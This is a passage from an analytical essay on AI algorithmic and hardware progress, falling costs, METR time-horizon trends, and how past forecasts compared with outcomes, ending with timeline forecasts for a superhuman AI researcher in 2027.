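*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in the exponents and found them negligible. Its evidence came from hundreds of published models, and the later ones generally used more compute, which makes it hard to separate improvement over time from improvement with scale. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem but cover a narrow range. Neither study settles the question for the largest models, though the different slopes for LSTMs and transformers are direct evidence that one important saving grew with scale.

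Researchers face the same choice when they use an ability score instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and that better methods raise the whole line equally. If ability rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a method that adds 5 points cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.2 at every scale. A method that makes the line steeper adds more points at large compute budgets than at small ones.

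Forecasts of what happens when AI automates AI research depend on how algorithmic progress and compute interact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in AI ability that compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity. It contrasts the usual model, in which better algorithms multiply the value of any amount of compute, with an extreme one in which they help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In the second model, a sudden improvement in algorithms adds little ability until developers build more hardware.

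### Better data and better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the progress due to better model recipes from the progress due to better datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe, which fixes the architecture and training method, and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of Reddit-linked pages, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

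Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Adding separate effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so newer recipes mostly helped regardless of the dataset. If the two reductions multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months. That is slower than the eight months in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which is expected at small scale if some reductions grow with compute.

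The split may look different in large models. Patel and Han argue that a small model has little capacity and benefits more from careful filtering, while a large one can absorb worse text. Heavy filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a large training run would have to repeat it many times. Many recipe changes keep very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would not measure. Filtering may also tailor the data to the benchmarks, since the newest datasets use classifiers trained to pick text that improves performance.

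### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, documents software progress in detail, though on a small scale. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible, always on eight H100 chips. The baseline in May 2024 took 45 minutes. The 20th record, in January 2025, took 3.0 minutes, and the 27th, that July, took 2.8.

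Three curves drawn through the baseline and the 20th entry give very different predictions for July:

| Curve | Predicted time for the 27th entry |
|---|---|
| Exponential in calendar time | 21 seconds |
| Exponential in the number of records | 1.1 minutes |
| Power law in the number of records | 2.3 minutes |
| Actual time | 2.8 minutes |

The power law, which resembles Wright's law with records in place of units produced, came closest but was still too optimistic. It also had the advantage of being given the number of future records. Effort might explain the slowdown better than either variable, since nobody set a record for about four months after late January. But the list names contributors without counting their hours or failed attempts, so it can't show whether people tried less or the remaining improvements were harder to find. The contest also measures elapsed time, which faster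 code and lower-precision numbers can reduce without reducing the number of operations.

### Multiplying hardware and software

Hardware and software savings multiply, because better hardware lowers the price of each operation and better software lowers the number of operations needed. Suppose hardware halves the price of an operation every 24 months, as Nvidia's data-centre chips did for 16-bit arithmetic, and software halves the number of operations every eight months. Over two years, hardware contributes one halving and software contributes three, so the cost of a $16 million training run falls to $1 million, halving every six months. Hardware alone would have reduced it to $8 million, and software alone to $2 million.

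The estimated fall in cost changes greatly if software savings depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for hardware. Together, these gains would make a small training run 640 times cheaper. With the 22,000-fold estimate for software, the same calculation gives a cost reduction of about 700,000-fold.

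### Cheaper old abilities, dearer new ones

While the price of any fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model on the three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* rose 3- to 18-fold a year. New records came from larger models and longer reasoning. Both trends would hold if, for example, each year's best model cost three times as much per task as its predecessor did when new, while the price of any given level of performance fell tenfold a year.

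| Level of performance | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of year 0 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Best of year 1 | Not available | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Best of year 2 | Not available | Not available | $9.00 |

After two years, the performance of year 0 costs a hundredth as much, while the best performance available costs nine times what the best cost in year 0.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more on each answer. Among the models with the best value for money on science questions, the log odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year after controlling for cost. The same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set records, but seven models are too few to conclude much from. In mathematics and software, higher spending explained much less of the improvement.

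Users' bills depend on which models they choose. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% from its peak in March 2026, to 68 cents in September. Part of that fall came from buyers switching to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

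Developers' own spending has grown quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The bill, which includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, grew about fourfold a year on these figures.

The high initial price of a new ability may fall quickly. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later if the price fell tenfold a year. That rate could slow, because models below a certain size probably cannot do complex work, however good their training. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the price of a given benchmark score may be falling faster than the price of the work it represents.

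## How forecasts made from these trends turned out

Some forecasters extend a trend in one quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Others use that trend to predict something else, such as the year when a machine will match human intelligence. The second kind of forecast requires an assumption about how the two are connected, and the largest errors have often come from that assumption rather than from the trend itself.

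### Components, clock speeds and disks

In 1965, Moore forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which would require ten doublings in ten years. He later counted nine, a roughly 500-fold rise, so his forecast was about twice the actual number.

Moore's 1975 revision was more impressive because it predicted a change in the trend. Nine doublings had brought the best chips of 1975 to about 33,000 components. Another decade of yearly doubling would have given 34 million, while doubling every two years would have given about one million. The one-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s had about two million, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Moore was right that cleverer design could add little more, but he expected the slowdown a little too late. Yearly doubling until the end of the 1970s, then doubling every two years, would have allowed up to six million components by 1985.

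In 1996 Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, forecast that a processor in 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. Intel's main desktop chips of 2011 had about a billion transistors but ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Both forecasts extended long trends. The clock speed fell short because it depended on falling voltage as well as smaller transistors, and voltage stopped falling. The transistor count depended only on smaller transistors.

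Disk prices fell much less than forecast. In 2009 Mark Kryder and Chang Soo Kim calculated that if disks kept improving by 40% a year, a small two-platter drive would hold 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020. In 2020, $40 bought one or two terabytes. The 40% rate depended on new recording methods arriving on time, but manufacturers had used up most of the gain from one method, and its successor, which heats the disk as it writes, reached customers years late. Floods in Thailand in 2011 also raised prices.

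### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss is the best-known success of a neural scaling law. According to its March 2023 technical report, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law plus a floor to their losses on code kept out of training, then extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

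The forecast of GPT-4's loss was a long extrapolation, over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the loss above the floor would shrink to about a fifth over that range. But the forecast applied to one company's methods and one kind of text, and it did not cover what GPT-4 would be able to do.

OpenAI also tried to predict what share of short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good for most levels of difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test. Extending that trend would have meant a still lower score for GPT-4, but it got almost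 everything right.

Forecasting loss by date is harder than forecasting it from compute. Someone who extended OpenAI's trend in February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by late November, but at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after the break, it fell by about 0.12. The scaling law may have held throughout, because it doesn't specify how quickly OpenAI would raise its effective compute.

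### Kurzweil and Moravec

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through conversation. It is too early to judge the prediction, but it now looks much more plausible than most researchers found it for two decades.

Kurzweil may still be right that a machine will pass the test by 2029, but he was wrong about both steps he thought would lead there. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a brain has, and engineers to learn the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans. Using his estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, enough H100s to match it in 8-bit arithmetic cost about $150,000 in 2023. Developers spent far more than $1,000 on hardware, and they trained networks on text instead of copying the brain.

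Kurzweil's 2029 date for machine intelligence seems never to have depended closely on the hardware trend. In his 1999 book, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2019. By 2005, his formula gave 2023 for that milestone, even with a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, but he kept the 2029 date for machine intelligence.

Kurzweil rated his wider set of predictions for 2009 more highly than outside volunteers did. In 2010 he rated 86% of his 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had volunteers assess a similar list, and they judged a little under half to be true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, the volunteers rated more than half as plainly false. Many of the predictions were about how people would use technology, which a trend in computation per dollar does not determine.

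The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more accurate forecast about hardware. In 1998 he compared the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A $1,600 gaming card on sale in 2023 did about 8 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second. An arithmetic operation is not the same as an instruction, but the forecast was roughly right, largely because Moravec's estimate for the brain was a hundredth of Kurzweil's.

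Moravec was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected robots to have the mental powers of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040, but computers learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots were still poor at housework. He had earlier observed that reasoning is easier for computers than perception and movement, which should have made him doubt that machines would follow the order of evolution.

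### Estimates based on the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was a more careful attempt to predict AI ability from hardware. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, from the computation a person's brain does while they grow up (about 10²⁴ FLOP) to all the computation nervous systems did during evolution (about 10⁴¹). She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

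Cotra assumed that hardware price-performance would double every 2.5 years, close to the rate that Epoch AI later measured for graphics processors. Her software assumption was weaker. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but Hernandez and Brown had already measured a halving time of 15 or 16 months for image classifiers.

Her assumption reduces the compute needed by a factor of four to eight over six years. Patel and Han's later estimate for small models, a halving every 13 months, gives a factor of about 46, and a halving every eight months gives 512. Hardware progress at her rate would take 6 to 18 years to make up the difference. The halving time alone could therefore account for more than her move from 2050 to 2040.

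Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) were far more sceptical. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they estimated the probability of each of ten steps necessary for AI that could do almost any valuable job, including physical work, for under $25 an hour. Multiplying these probabilities gave a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043.

Their lowest probability estimate, 16%, was for getting the running cost down. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and expected chips to improve at most 100-fold over 15 years. The chip forecast looks reasonable so far, since a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years gives a 64- to 181-fold gain over that period. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% improvement a year would give about 400-fold, but that rate comes from only three years of data.

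Using the brain to estimate how much computation the work needs now looks like the weaker step. Performing 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s, which would cost $400,000 an hour at Runpod's October 2026 price. AI systems already do professional software work with a tiny fraction of that computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that the true requirement could be 10,000 times lower, or about ten H100s. For software work, that end of their range best fits the evidence of 2026.

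Correcting this step would change their conclusion less than one might expect. Even if the steps for running cost, algorithms and fast learning were all certain to succeed, the probabilities of the other seven, which include good robots, enough chip factories and no major war over Taiwan, would multiply to only 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a long chain of steps produces a low probability even when most of them are likely. The result therefore depends on whether a delay in robots or factories would last until 2043, and evidence about chips or language models cannot settle that.

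### Extending METR's trend by twenty months

Extrapolating one measure of ability avoids comparisons with the brain. METR's time horizon provides a simple test of this approach. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours in November 2026.

The forecast depends heavily on which earlier models set the trend. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. It gave several doubling times. The table applies these doubling times, and a round figure of four months, to a one-hour horizon.

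| Doubling time | Data behind it | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Original tasks, models from 2019 | 7 hours |
| 165 days | Original tasks, models from 2023 | 13 hours |
| 131 days | Revised tasks, models from 2023 | 25 hours |
| 4 months | Round figure for the faster trend | 32 hours |
| 109 days | Original tasks, models from 2024 | 48 hours |
| 89 days | Revised tasks, models from 2024 | 117 hours |

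The seven-month trend was clearly too slow. METR's estimate of a one-hour horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 95% interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Even starting from 106 minutes, doubling every seven months gives only 13 hours.

The 131-day trend comes close to the reported figure, but it was not available in March 2025 because it includes models released later that year. It therefore already reflects about half of the period being forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* recounts that METR had a hint at the time, from six data points, that horizons had been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Those rates give forecasts of 16 to 102 hours. The faster trend was the better guide, but METR could not yet tell from the data how much faster it was.

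The most recent trend overestimated progress after Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours. Over the next twelve months, a doubling time of 89 days would have raised the horizon to 93 hours, and one of 131 days to 37 hours. The horizon actually reached 27 hours, which implies a doubling time of about five months, compared with METR's November estimate of 3.6 months. One possible reason is that the newer, harder tasks give lower horizons than the old ones would have.

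Cotra's forecasts show how easy it was to overcorrect. When Opus 4.5 was the best model METR had measured, she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra decided that progress had been too fast for 24 hours to remain plausible. The 27-hour horizon reported in November was close to her original forecast, although it was measured on different tasks.

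Others had expected faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours on METR's original tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

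Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR treated these times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included uncertainty about them, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error mostly cancels when comparing two models, but it would not cancel if the human testers on harder tasks were also more skilled, which the public data cannot rule out.

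A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

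METR's revised horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, mostly across that easy range. Growth then sped up, although a forecaster who knew this should have expected it to slow.

### Eighteen months of other forecasts

In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He included his own forecasts, some of which he made in August 2025 for a forecasting panel called LEAP.

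| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
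| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* scenario: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered extreme when it came out in 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

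On FrontierMath, Todd was wrong about the speed of progress as well as the starting point. He expected 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In log odds, he expected a rise of 4.2 over three to four years, but the actual score rose by 3.2 in about nine months, which is three to four times as fast.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large in log odds as a rise from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who watched percentage points missed progress on hard benchmarks until scores began to rise steeply.

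Forecasts based on judgment were even further off than forecasts based on trends. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem that hard by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

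Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion a year, may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment. Anyone forecasting those effects from benchmark scores alone would have expected them too early.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published revisions to its forecasts and explained them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that programs so well that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

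Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. He lowered it because of how impressive Opus 4.6 was, so some of the change in his forecast came from a new judgment about the target rather than from the measured trend.

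By August the group considered this dependence on a target a serious flaw. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Their method estimates how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, for example from 0.5 (engineers working 1.5 times as fast) to 1 (twice as fast).

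METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Within the previous three months, even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that at less than 4%.

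All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's methods give these dates:

| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
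| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| August model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. The February date comes from the small fraction of simulated histories in which progress was already 1.7 times as fast by November. The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which implies slower growth.

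Outsiders also can't easily check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends heavily on that condition. If the time horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 28,000 hours, or 14 working years, after three years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after the same three years. The second doubling is only 0.36 months shorter in this case than at a constant doubling time, a difference far too small to measure.

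### Checkable and open-ended work

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI has improved much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They expect rapid progress to continue and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think how quickly people and organisations adapt will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will.

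Most of the forecasts that proved too low concerned tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. METR's November tests of judgment gave much weaker results. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these results did not surprise him and that researchers need to do much more work on such tests.

Evidence from ordinary work supports the objection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

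OpenAI's internal figures suggest that reliability is a large part of the problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. The 46% figure implies a 50% success horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27. When Naam compared the same models at 80% success, extrapolations of METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is wider at 80% because success on real work declines more gradually as tasks get longer, so agents sometimes finish long tasks but also fail many short ones. Some real requests may also be impossible, which would lower any model's success rate.

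Mathematics is a partial counterexample. Todd expected AI to produce new ideas much later than it solved hard problems with known answers, and that did not happen. But a proof can be checked even when the idea behind it is new, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI can choose which question to study.

The ability to pick promising experiments, which Lifland and colleagues call research taste, is central to the forecasts for 2027 because a superhuman AI researcher would need it. Their simplest method extends a straight line through estimates of research taste. Companies learn whether an experiment was worth running only after using the time and compute to run it, so models get much less feedback on these choices than on a program or a proof. If research taste improves more slowly for that reason, the dates for 2027 could be too early even if time horizons on checkable tasks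 keep doubling every few months.
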